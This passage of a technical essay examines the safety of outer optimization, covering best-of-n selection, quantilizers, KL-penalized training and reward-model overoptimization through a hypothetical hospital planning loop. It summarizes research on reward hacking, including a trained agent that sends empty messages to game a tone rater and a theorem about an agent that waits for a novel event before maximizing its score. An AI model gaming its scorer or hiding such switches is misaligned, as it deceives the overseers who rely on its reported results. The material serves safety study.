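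Ngo also argued that an AI might do excellent science with much less agency than human scientists have, because evolution optimized people hard for gaining power over one another and hardly at all for science. Yudkowsky answered that gaining power and doing science rely on shared mechanisms, just as a system that has learned to drive red cars has very nearly learned to drive blue ones, even if nobody trained it on a blue car.

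Yudkowsky said that a theorem-proving machine built around a pattern-recognizing model would need an outer framework to direct its search, like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero. He thought such a machine could plausibly be superhuman at formal proofs without being an agent. He expected designs with "search factored out" to become dangerous more slowly, but said this was not a general formula for safety.

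He also expected the system that eventually kills people to have a setting, such as search depth, that makes it more dangerous when someone increases it. The number of candidates in a selection loop is such a setting. The hospital's managers can see this number and keep it low, which they couldn't do with a search hidden in a model's weights, but they can also raise it.

### A hundred plans to cure cancer

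*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) retells a conversation in which the researcher John Wentworth tried to explain Yudkowsky's point by counting plans. In the example, a developer asks an honest *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, how to cure cancer, and intends to read each plan and reject the unfriendly ones. People tend to imagine getting 100 plans, of which perhaps half are reasonable.

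Wentworth objects that the space of possible plans is exponentially large and that most plans in it don't work. Most that do work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any hard task. Most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, because human values take many bits to specify and a plan is unlikely to respect them by chance. The developer would have to read a great many plans to find a good one, and might not be able to recognize it. This argument depends only on what the possible plans are like, so it applies even if no agent is involved.

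In the comments under the dialogue, Ngo replied that if the task were winning a chess game against a grandmaster instead of curing cancer, the same steps would lead to the conclusion that a chess program is dangerous, which is clearly wrong. He guessed that the argument also failed for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but he was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Curing cancer, founding a huge company and solving the alignment problem fall somewhere in between. Because the argument has the same form in every case, we can't tell from its form where the danger starts.

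Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how difficult a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo agreed this made sense but asked why the danger should start at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task would be. A powerful agent would behave badly on almost any task, so imagining one working on cancer doesn't help answer that question.

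Wentworth's count also treats all possible plans alike, whereas a sampler writes some far more often than others. The important figure is the share of the sampler's *successful* plans that are harmful, which can vary greatly with the task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 999 in every 1,000 drafts are harmless. For the hospital, one harmless draft in five shortens waits, and so does every harmful one. That gives about 200 harmless successes for each harmful one, so a manager who reads them has a good chance of choosing well.

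The same sampler could also be given a problem that nobody has solved, where one in 10 million harmless drafts works and one in 1,000 harmful drafts works. The sampler would produce harmful drafts no more often than before, but about ten harmful plans would succeed for each harmless one. Wentworth's worry would be justified for this problem but mostly misplaced for the hospital. Neither he nor Ngo gives such figures for curing cancer.

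### Are the sampler and scorer together an agent?

Even if the hospital's sampler has no aims and its scorer makes honest predictions, the two together might be an agent. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can head left or right, but the floor is icy and it slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse heads right. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will head left. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe,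 but unlike the mouse, it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat isn't an agent by this test, because it would carry on as before if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have made a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way, because a trained model with frozen weights generally won't adapt but the training process will.

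Suppose evening clinics at the hospital start to lengthen waits because surgeons dislike them and leave. The sampler will keep proposing evening clinics as often as before unless someone mentions the problem in its prompt, in which case a good language model may well adapt. If the scorer is a fixed formula, the loop will keep choosing them too, much like the thermostat. But if staff keep the scorer up to date with new records, the loop's choices will change as the effects of its plans change, so the loop and the people who maintain it pass the test together.

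Kenton and colleagues also analyse *actor-critic* reinforcement learning, which closely resembles pairing a sampler with a scorer. A critic estimates the reward for each available action, and an actor uses those estimates to choose one. The critic's objective is to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the actual reward, while the actor's objective is to maximise the critic's estimate for the chosen action. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world. The paper calls this a modelling mistake, since in any practical sense the system is trying to influence both the reward and the state of the world that produces it. The incentive appears when the analyst models the actor and critic as a single agent.

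The paper acknowledges that whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on where the modeller draws its boundaries. The hospital therefore has a reason to examine the whole loop, even after someone has shown that each part is harmless.

Scoring predictions instead of results does not always help either. Researchers had proposed a recommender system that would maximize the clicks predicted by a model of its user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers fit this model to past clicks, its predictions may reflect how people change after seeing recommendations. The system's choices will then depend on those changes. A hospital scorer fitted to old records could have the same flaw. If earlier schemes discouraged patients from registering and the records showed shorter waits afterwards, the loop would favour similar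 schemes.

A predictor can sometimes become an agent without any change to the model. Bengio and colleagues wouldn't count a classifier trained to rate chess moves by quality as goal-directed, but someone who plays whichever move it rates highest has a chess agent. They concede that repeated queries to their own predictor, combined with outside code, can also make an agent.

Defenders of outer optimization can answer that this agent's goal is at least written down. Somebody wrote the instruction to play the highest-rated move, and can delete it. They also argue that some kinds of training are much more likely than others to produce an agent by accident. Training a system on a company's share price over several years, while it takes many actions a second, selects directly for the ability to steer the world, whereas training on fixed answers, regardless of their consequences, selects for that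 ability far less.

Critics accept that there is such a spectrum but expect people to drift toward its more agentic end. Any process that regularly turns a predictor's answers into actions in the world can create some kind of agent, even if nobody meant to make one. A less agentic method may also need more computation to reach the same ability. The extra computation could bring back some of the agency, and nobody has worked out the net effect.

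### Would good values be safer inside the model?

Some critics of external scorers would deliberately put the goal inside the model. They object to designs in which one component proposes plans and aims for high marks from another. Suppose developers who want an AI that makes diamonds build a grader to estimate how many diamonds a plan would yield, then train an actor to propose plans with high estimates. If this training works perfectly, the actor aims for a high estimate and pursues diamonds only as a way to get one. A plan that makes the grader overestimate would serve that aim just as well, so the grader has to withstand every trick a clever actor can find. Using a wiser grader would not change what the actor is aiming for.

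The same critics compare two ways of raising a child. A child who wants his mother to *judge* that he is working hard has a reason to deceive her, while a child who wants to work hard does not. The second child can still make bad mistakes, such as asking a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration, but he isn't looking for ways to fool himself.

A search can find a scorer's errors even when nothing in the loop is trying to fool the scorer. The hospital's sampler, as described so far, isn't trying to get a high score, though a model is more likely to develop that goal in the hospital's other arrangement, where managers train it on the score. A loop that examined every possible plan would include the ones the scorer overrates most, while a loop that examines four is exposed only to the scorer's errors on those four. This is why the critics also object to exhaustive search,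 but not to a person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best. They accept exhaustive search if the scorer approves only plans from a fixed list, but then people have to know the good plans already.

Defenders of scorers ask how anyone would get the right values into the model. A child whose mother tries to teach him to value hard work might come to value difficulty instead, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. A developer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones might reward the plan that produced it, and the model might learn to value pictures. Strong optimization towards the wrong thing is dangerous whether the error is in a scorer or in the model's own values, so listing the ways scorers fail isn't enough to make the case against using them. Developers who want to instil values also need reliable ways to judge what a model does, and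 those would improve scorers too.

Advocates of internal values answer that small errors matter less in values than in a grader. People have imperfect values and still treat their mothers well, whereas a grader that faces an exhaustive search can fail completely because of one plan it badly overrates. The defenders disagree, arguing that a model that values pictures of diamonds would pursue them with all its ability, and that a grader with errors may still be good enough if the actor can't find those errors.

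They add that choosing among two or three plans, as people usually do, isn't safe in itself, because safety also depends on where the plans came from. If the hospital's sampler had a hidden goal, every plan on a short list might serve it. This is a problem for both outer optimization and its critics. But putting values in the weights gives up the main attraction of an external scorer, which is that people can read it.

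### What each side would have to show

Critics who think the danger lies in strong search need to show that, on tasks worth doing, most of a sampler's successful plans become harmful before the loop becomes useful. This would take evidence from actual samplers on increasingly difficult tasks, since chess and galactic conquest settle only the extremes. Supporters of outer optimization need to identify valuable tasks for which a limited search through mostly harmless proposals is enough. They also need a reason to believe that people will limit the search even when a longer one would bring better scores.

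People who want to put good values inside the model need a training method that reliably does so, and a way to tell a model that has the intended values from one that has merely behaved well so far. Defenders of an external scorer need to show that, at the search strength they use in practice, their loop doesn't find the plans that the scorer badly overrates. The hospital's scorer would fail this test, because the telephone plan won after only four drafts.

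## How far can selection push a sampler's outputs?

The telephone plan could win after four drafts only because the sampler happened to write it. If the sampler rarely writes harmful plans, a short loop will rarely return one, however bad the scorer is. This is the main mathematical argument for outer selection, and its strength depends on how many drafts the loop draws, how many rounds it runs and how often the sampler writes harmful plans.

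### Counting the harmful drafts

Suppose the sampler writes a harmful plan with probability p. A single draft is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent drafts are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. Best-of-n can return a harmful plan only if at least one draft is harmful, which gives

probability of a harmful result ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If p is 1 in 10,000, best-of-100 returns a harmful plan at most about 1 per cent of the time. With 10,000 drafts, the limit rises to about 63 per cent.

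This bound holds for any scorer, even one that ranks every harmful plan above every harmless one, so the managers can use it without understanding the scorer, though they need to know p. If they read 30,000 drafts and found none harmful, they could be about 95 per cent confident that p was below 1 in 10,000, provided they would recognize a harmful plan. The bound covers only one run. If a hospital ran best-of-100 every day for a year, it would draw 36,500 drafts, and the chance of getting at least one harmful plan could be as high as 97 per cent.

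Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probability of each result when no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the chance that a single draft scores no higher than a given plan, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns that plan with probability

F^n − (F⁻)^n

because all n drafts must score no higher than the plan, but they can't all score lower. Suppose the hospital's sampler writes only the four plans from earlier, with these invented probabilities:

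| Plan (predicted recorded wait) | One draft | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text reminders (36 days) | 50% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Evening clinics (33 days) | 40% | 34.8% | under 0.1% |
| One shared queue (29 days) | 9% | 55.6% | 36.6% |
| Telephone registration only (21 days) | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |

With ten drafts, the shared queue is the likeliest winner. With a hundred, the telephone plan is.

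Long loops also bring diminishing returns. Beirami and colleagues prove that the winner of best-of-n outscores a fresh draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 99 per cent for 100 drafts and 99.99 per cent for 10,000. By this measure, going from 100 to 10,000 drafts gains less than one percentage point, but it raises the limit on harm in the earlier example from 1 per cent to 63 per cent.

However, this measure counts how often the winner is better, not by how much, and useful drafts may be rare on a hard problem. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that n must be very large if the sampler seldom produces good outputs. A loop that runs long enough to find a rare solution may also find a rare harm. Keeping n small is therefore a good precaution for the hospital's ordinary problems but much less useful for the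 unsolved ones that worried Wentworth.

### Picking at random from the top

A *quantilizer* deliberately limits selection. It ranks possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Jessica Taylor designed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and presented it in a 2016 paper. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer, which picks from the top 10 per cent, is guaranteed to be at most 10 times that of following the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

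A quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of the sampler's actions and scales up their probabilities, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the sampler.

The managers could approximate a 0.01-quantilizer by drawing 10,000 drafts and choosing at random among the best 100. If p is 1 in 10,000, they will draw one harmful draft on average. Even if harmful drafts always score among the best 100, the managers will pick one only 1 per cent of the time. If they kept the single best draft instead, that chance could be as high as 63 per cent.

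Best-of-100 has the same 1 per cent limit and needs far fewer drafts. The quantilizer's extra sampling gives it slightly better scores, since its average pick outscores 99.5 per cent of drafts, compared with 99 per cent for best-of-100. According to MIRI, no strategy with the same guaranteed limit on harm can do better.

The guarantee is less reassuring when ordinary plans already have hidden harms. In the hospital's original table, each of the three honest plans has two hidden days of waiting. A 0.01-quantilizer can multiply the average hidden wait by 100, so if that average is two days, the guarantee would allow 200. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also shows that the guarantee needs a limit on how far the scorer can underrate an action. Without that limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, because it might miss something valuable that plain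 imitation would have kept.

Carey tested the idea on three games whose scores rewarded the wrong thing. In one, the score for a simulated hopping robot measured how far it leaned forward, so a reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. Carey's quantilizers limited optimization by imitating only the higher-scoring human play, and they beat the reinforcement learning agents on true performance in all three games. But they clearly beat imitation of all the human play, which involves no optimization, in only one game, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two.

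### Distance from the sampler

Researchers usually measure how far selection or training has moved a model's outputs by *KL divergence*. To calculate it, take an output from the new distribution, divide its new probability by its base probability, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over outputs from the new distribution:

KL(new ‖ base) = average of ln(new probability / base probability)

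The result is in nats, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For best-of-n it is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 3.6 nats for 100 drafts and 8.2 nats for 10,000. Researchers had commonly treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and their counterexample is a fair coin. If the scorer rates heads above tails, the most that selection can do is return heads every time, which is a shift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 12.8 nats for a million tosses.

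The formula is nearly exact for long texts because the sampler almost never produces the same text twice. If no plan has a probability above one in a billion, the error for 100 drafts is at most 0.00002 nats.

The number of drafts gives a tighter limit on rare harms than KL divergence does, because KL divergence is an average. Best-of-100 sampling can't multiply any output's probability by more than 100, so a harm that the base model produces 1 time in 10,000 stays below 1 per cent. Best-of-100 is 3.6 nats from the base model, but another distribution at the same KL divergence could produce that harm 47 per cent of the time. A developer who reports only a trained model's KL divergence therefore gives a much weaker assurance than one who reports the number of drafts in a single round of selection.

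### Training can aim at nearly the same outputs

Liu and colleagues write the drift penalty in reinforcement learning as a KL divergence, so training tries to maximize

average score − β × KL(new ‖ base)

where β is the price of each nat. A high β keeps the model close to the base distribution, and a low β lets it chase the score.

This problem has an exact solution. The best new distribution gives each output a probability proportional to

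base probability × exp(score / β)

Call this the target distribution, and let Z be the sum of these products, which is needed to make the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting the target into the training objective turns it into

β ln Z − β × KL(new ‖ target)

Training can't change β ln Z, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the new distribution equals the target. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the base distribution as the prior and the score as evidence about which outputs are good.

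In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that as outputs get longer, best-of-n becomes equivalent to the optimum of KL-limited training if n equals e raised to the KL budget. A budget of 4.6 nats corresponds to about 100 drafts. The proof assumes that the model chooses each symbol independently of the ones before it and that the score is a sum over symbols. Neither assumption fits a hospital plan, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that realistic cases generally don't meet them. In their small example, with sequences of ten symbols from a three-letter alphabet, best-of-3 comes very close to the optimum.

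The size of a score, however, affects KL-penalized training but not best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. For the four hospital plans, with the base probabilities in the table and β set to 5 days, perfect KL-penalized training would produce the telephone plan 11 per cent of the time, close to the 9.6 per cent for best-of-10. If the scorer became even more wrong about that plan and predicted a wait of 11 days instead of 21, training would produce it 48 per cent of the time. Best-of-10 would still produce it 9.6 per cent of the time, because it was already ranked first.

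Neither training nor selection usually hits the target exactly. Training approximates it by adjusting the model's weights, and selection does so by drawing more drafts. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that sampling the next word from the target would require adding up every possible continuation of the text, which is infeasible for long text. They also propose choosing the number of drafts at random, from a Poisson distribution, before keeping the best. If scores are spread evenly, this comes within 0.007 nats of the target's KL divergence at the same average score, without any training.

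A reader who saw only the hospital's plans might not be able to tell whether the managers had trained the model or selected from its drafts, even though only training changes the model's weights.

Training is done once, but best-of-n has to generate n drafts for every request. By Yang and colleagues' rule, a shift of 10 nats takes about 22,000 drafts per request, and 20 nats takes about 485 million. Training can reach 20 nats fairly easily. Hardly anyone has the compute to push a single round of selection very far, so it is safer in practice than the theory alone would suggest. The compute it requires also gives developers a strong reason to train instead.

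### Several rounds multiply the effect

Running selection in rounds can push it further with fewer drafts. Suppose the managers draw ten drafts, keep the winner, show it to the sampler and ask for ten new versions, each with one more change. After six rounds they have used 60 drafts.

In each round, any particular change is at most ten times as likely to win as it is to appear in a single draft. These factors multiply over six rounds, so selection can make a particular sequence of changes up to a million times as likely as it would be in six revisions without selection. If the managers instead drew 60 complete six-change sequences and kept the best, no sequence could become more than 60 times as likely. Both methods score 60 candidates, although each complete sequence takes more writing than a single change. The KL divergence from the sampler without selection is at most 8.4 nats for the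 six rounds and 3.1 nats for the single choice among 60 sequences.

The telephone plan could come about through six successive changes. One shortens the registration desk's hours, another closes the online form, another moves the desk's work to a phone line, and so on until patients can register only between 9 and 10 in the morning. Suppose each change has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in a draft once the previous ones are in place. Without selection, the full sequence has a probability of one in a million. If the scorer always ranks the next change first, each is selected in its round with probability 65 per cent, and the full sequence has a probability of 7.6 per cent. A single round of selection among 60 complete sequences would produce the full sequence at most 0.006 per cent of the time.

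The original np argument still holds here, but p has changed. If the sampler's chance of writing a harmful plan stayed below 1 in 10,000 for every prompt the loop could construct, 60 drafts would still produce one at most 0.6 per cent of the time, however they were divided into rounds. In the example, the chance rises to 1 in 10 by the last round, because the prompt then contains a plan with five of the six changes and a draft only has to add the sixth. Managers who estimated p from first-round drafts would have underestimated it for later rounds.

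A loop can do the same inside a single answer by choosing the best of several continuations for each passage in turn. Beirami and colleagues note that this generally gets a similar trade-off between score and KL divergence with a tenth as many candidates. Quantilizers have the problem too, and MIRI says they behave poorly in repeated games. Six 0.1-quantilizers in a row can multiply the probability of a sequence by a million. Ranking whole sequences and quantilizing once would limit the factor to 10, but the managers would have to commit to all six changes before seeing how any worked.

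### When the base distribution can't be trusted

All these limits multiply the sampler's ordinary rate of harm, so they guarantee little if that rate is high. If one draft in 20 is harmful, best-of-60 could return a harmful draft 95 per cent of the time. A sampler with aims of its own might well have a rate that high, but one without them could too, in a situation nobody had tested.

The natural remedy is to use a sampler that imitates trustworthy people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a learned imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Training penalizes an imitator heavily for failing to expect something people do, but much less for giving a small probability to something they never do. An optimizer can exploit that small probability.

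A hospital manager might never switch off the phone line to improve the figures. A few years of records can't rule this out, so an imitator trained on them might give it a probability of one in a million. A policy that matches the imitator, including this one-in-a-million chance, has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the manager, whose own probability of doing it is zero.

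Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this in a new situation. They study an idealized imitator that considers every computable theory of how people behave and gives shorter theories more weight. For any theory of the managers' behaviour, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave the same way until a particular event, then start choosing whatever gets the highest score. If the event has never happened, both theories fit the records equally well, so the imitator can give more weight to the ordinary theory only because it is shorter.

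The extra length is small if the event and the score are simple to describe. If it is 20 bits (an invented figure), the imitator must give the theory with the switch at least about a millionth of the weight it gives the ordinary one. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes the score for the rest of its deployment therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long the deployment lasts.

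More data helps surprisingly little. The imitator can learn from it what people do in situations that used to be new, but other simple events still won't have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. At the hospital, such an event might be the first strike by booking staff or the first week of a new records system.

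One experiment used Mixtral, an openly available language model, in a conversation between a teacher and a student. An agent learned to write the teacher's lines and received a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The unmodified model wrote the student's lines and served as the base distribution. Over the whole conversation, the agent could move at most 10 or 20 nats from the base.

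With 20 nats, the teacher ended up sending empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, and the program that rated tone gave each one a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty messages, and the base model then continued the pattern almost unaided. With 10 nats, the teacher went silent only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of cases and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent.

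A shift of 10 nats is enough to select behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent like this even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from real conversations than from the base model's version of them. They acknowledge that the result was bad but not catastrophic, and that the idealized imitator is far from any real system. They also note that one step of the theoretical argument relies on behaviour being simple because it maximizes the reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons.

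A single round of selection would be harder to derail in this way than the trained agent in that test. Best-of-100 could raise the frequency of a pattern from 1 in 22,000 to less than half a per cent. But a loop that selected each of the teacher's replies in turn might produce the pattern with far fewer drafts, since it would only need to start the silence.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible theories about what people would do, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If even one plausible theory gives zero probability to the managers switching off the phone line, so does the imitator, and no amount of selection can raise that. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator stops and asks a person for help. With high probability, anything close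 to this imitator is at least as close to the people themselves. The drawback is that the assistant sometimes declines to act, most often in the unfamiliar situations where the managers might want advice. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build such an imitator, but suggested that combining several models might be a start.

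## What happens to results when the scorer is wrong?

Even a scorer that is right on average can overrate the plan a loop selects, because the loop keeps only the best score. Suppose the hospital's scorer overestimates some waits and underestimates others, with no overall bias. Most winning plans score best partly because they are good and partly because the scorer underestimates their waits, so when staff carry out the winning plan, the wait tends to be longer than predicted. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder usually overestimates what the item is worth.

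### How much of a winning score is luck?

Suppose each plan's true value and the scorer's error are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is their sum. The highest of 1,000 draws from that distribution averages about 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of this is real. When both parts are normal with mean zero,

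expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Here the two variances are equal, so the winner's expected true value is half its score, about 2.3. A perfect scorer would have found a plan worth 3.24. If each standard deviation were five days, the managers would expect to cut waits by 23 days compared with an average plan, but would actually cut them by about 11.

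The curse makes results fall short of forecasts, but it doesn't make a longer search harmful. In this example, the winner's expected true value rises from 1.1 with 10 drafts to 1.8 with 100, 2.3 with 1,000 and 3.4 with a million. The managers could correct the forecasts by halving every predicted saving, but the same plan would still win. A correction would change the ranking only if they knew that the scorer was less reliable about some plans than others and shrank those plans' scores more.

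### When a few errors are enormous

The steady improvement depends on large errors being extremely rare. With normally distributed errors, the scorer overrates a plan by more than 6 about once in a billion drafts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as their size grows.

Suppose the chance that the scorer overrates a draft by more than x is 1/x², for every x above 1. Among a million drafts, the largest error is typically around 1,000 and the second largest a few hundred less, while the best true value is about 4.9. The draft with the largest error will almost certainly win, and on average its true value is no better than a randomly picked draft's. With ten drafts, the largest error is about 3, so true value still affects which one wins. As the number of drafts grows, the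 winner's expected true value rises above the sampler's average and then falls back to it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove two results about a loop that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. If the scorer's error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the sampler's average. If the error's tail is thin enough and the true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the expected true value without limit.

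Both results assume independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. The scorer's error on the telephone plan, for example, is large for the same reason the plan is bad. Selecting for such errors can leave patients worse off than picking a draft at random.

Kwa and colleagues tested two learned scorers for heavy tails. The scores from one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal across 16,000 answers written by a chat model, which suggests that its errors have thin tails too. Its scores for random strings were harder to interpret. They also used an algorithm to search for text with unusually high scores. The best text it found was so improbable that a model producing it 1 per cent of the time would be about 13 nats from the base distribution. The model's average score would rise by less than 0.03.

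### True value rises, peaks and falls

In experiments, selection has made results worse despite thin tails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known such experiment, using models from the GPT-3 family. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a learned scorer with 6 billion parameters instead and called its ratings the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against each proxy scorer, using best-of-n with up to 60,000 drafts and, separately, reinforcement learning.

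With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxy scorers did better, as did those trained on more comparisons, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the fall. They think the main cause is that selection reaches answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the scorer may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

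Individual questions are much messier than the averages. One riddle asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts the winner was "A sponge". With 100 it was an answer about a tornado, whose proxy score was nearly four times as high and whose gold score was below the sampler's average. With 30,000 it was a pothole, which had the highest gold score of all. (A gold scorer that rates a pothole above a sponge is not a perfect substitute for people either.)

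Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true value can change direction at most once as n grows, which would make the best n easy to search for. The theorem can't hold for every scorer. Suppose the hospital's four plans, from the worst score to the best, had true values of 0, 1, 0 and 1. With the base probabilities used earlier (50, 40, 9 and 1 per cent), the winner's expected true value would be 0.41 with one draft, 0.63 with three, 0.30 with 30 and 0.63 again with 100. A single peak still reasonably describes averages over many questions, but the n that is best for the average question need not be best for each one.

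The height of the peak depends on how much data the scorer was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter scorer for the gold scores and trained proxy scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 drafts each. The peak gain, reached at the best n, grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

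This growth is very slow. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40 per cent. The theory also caps the gain that M comparisons can support, however the developers use them. It implies that the useful number of drafts grows at a rate between the square root of M and M. A hospital with a few hundred records of past schemes therefore has little reason to draw a million drafts.

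### Weak scorers and strong ones

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested four learned scorers on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems where an answer's true value is whether it is correct. Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, generated the answers. The table shows how its accuracy changed, compared with a single draft, under plain best-of-n and under a more cautious rule that the next part explains.

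| Scorer | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest scorer, accuracy rose at first and then fell until the loop did worse than no selection. The two strongest scorers still gave large gains after 8,192 drafts, and caution made no clear difference with them.

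Huang and colleagues also prove that a low average error offers limited protection. Developers can measure a scorer's error on ordinary drafts, but best-of-n can make an unusual draft up to n times as likely, so the average squared error on winners can be n times as large. The resulting loss can grow in proportion to the scorer's typical error times the square root of n. If that error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the possible loss is about 0.1 with 100 drafts and about 1, the whole scale, with 10,000. This is a worst case, but they construct examples in which the loss grows at about this rate.

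### Selecting less greedily

The simplest remedy is to stop at the best n, but finding it requires the true values that the scorer was supposed to replace. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once, by having people or a more expensive scorer rate a sample of outputs. The hospital could do something similar by following a few dozen past schemes from each patient's first call.

Another option is *soft best-of-n*. It draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to

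exp(λ × score)

In soft best-of-n, every candidate has the same chance of being chosen when λ is zero, and the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, using a proxy score that matched the true value except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true value. As the number of drafts grew, the true value of the answers chosen by ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5 per cent of answers, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ delivered about 10 per cent more true value than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 drafts onwards.

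They also trained small scorers on comparisons with a quarter of the labels flipped, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where true value rose and then fell, tuning λ kept it at the peak. For scorers that disagreed with the true value from the start, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the scorer.

Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule also favours the top-scoring draft less strongly than best-of-n does. It sets a cut-off score and accepts drafts in proportion to how far they exceed it. If the cut-off is 5, a draft that scores 10 is five times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 6, whereas best-of-n would always pick the 10. This limits how much more likely selection can make any output, however many drafts are sampled. With the weakest scorer in the table, the rule turned a 5.6 per cent loss into a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Overall it tended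 to do slightly better than taking the best of 8,192, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

Sriraman and Block's theoretical analysis is more favorable to best-of-n. They judge a method by its win rate, which is how often its output beats an ordinary draft, and measure the scorer's error by how often it misranks a pair of drafts. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best any method can do, though it still gets worse when n is too large. Picking at random from the top 1/M of the drafts, as a quantilizer does, has nearly the same guarantee and doesn't get worse as the number of drafts grows. However, win rate ignores how bad a loss is, so it is a less suitable measure where a single bad output can do serious harm, as in a hospital, than it is for a chatbot.

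None of these rules distinguishes a well-founded high score from a guess. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tries to do this by training a second network to reproduce the scorer's internal representation of ordinary answers. The second network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the method subtracts its error from the score as a measure of unfamiliarity.

Their sampler was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the main scorer was the same weak OASST model, and n went up to 512. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, but also tested it on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives accuracy at the best n and, after the arrow, at 512 drafts.

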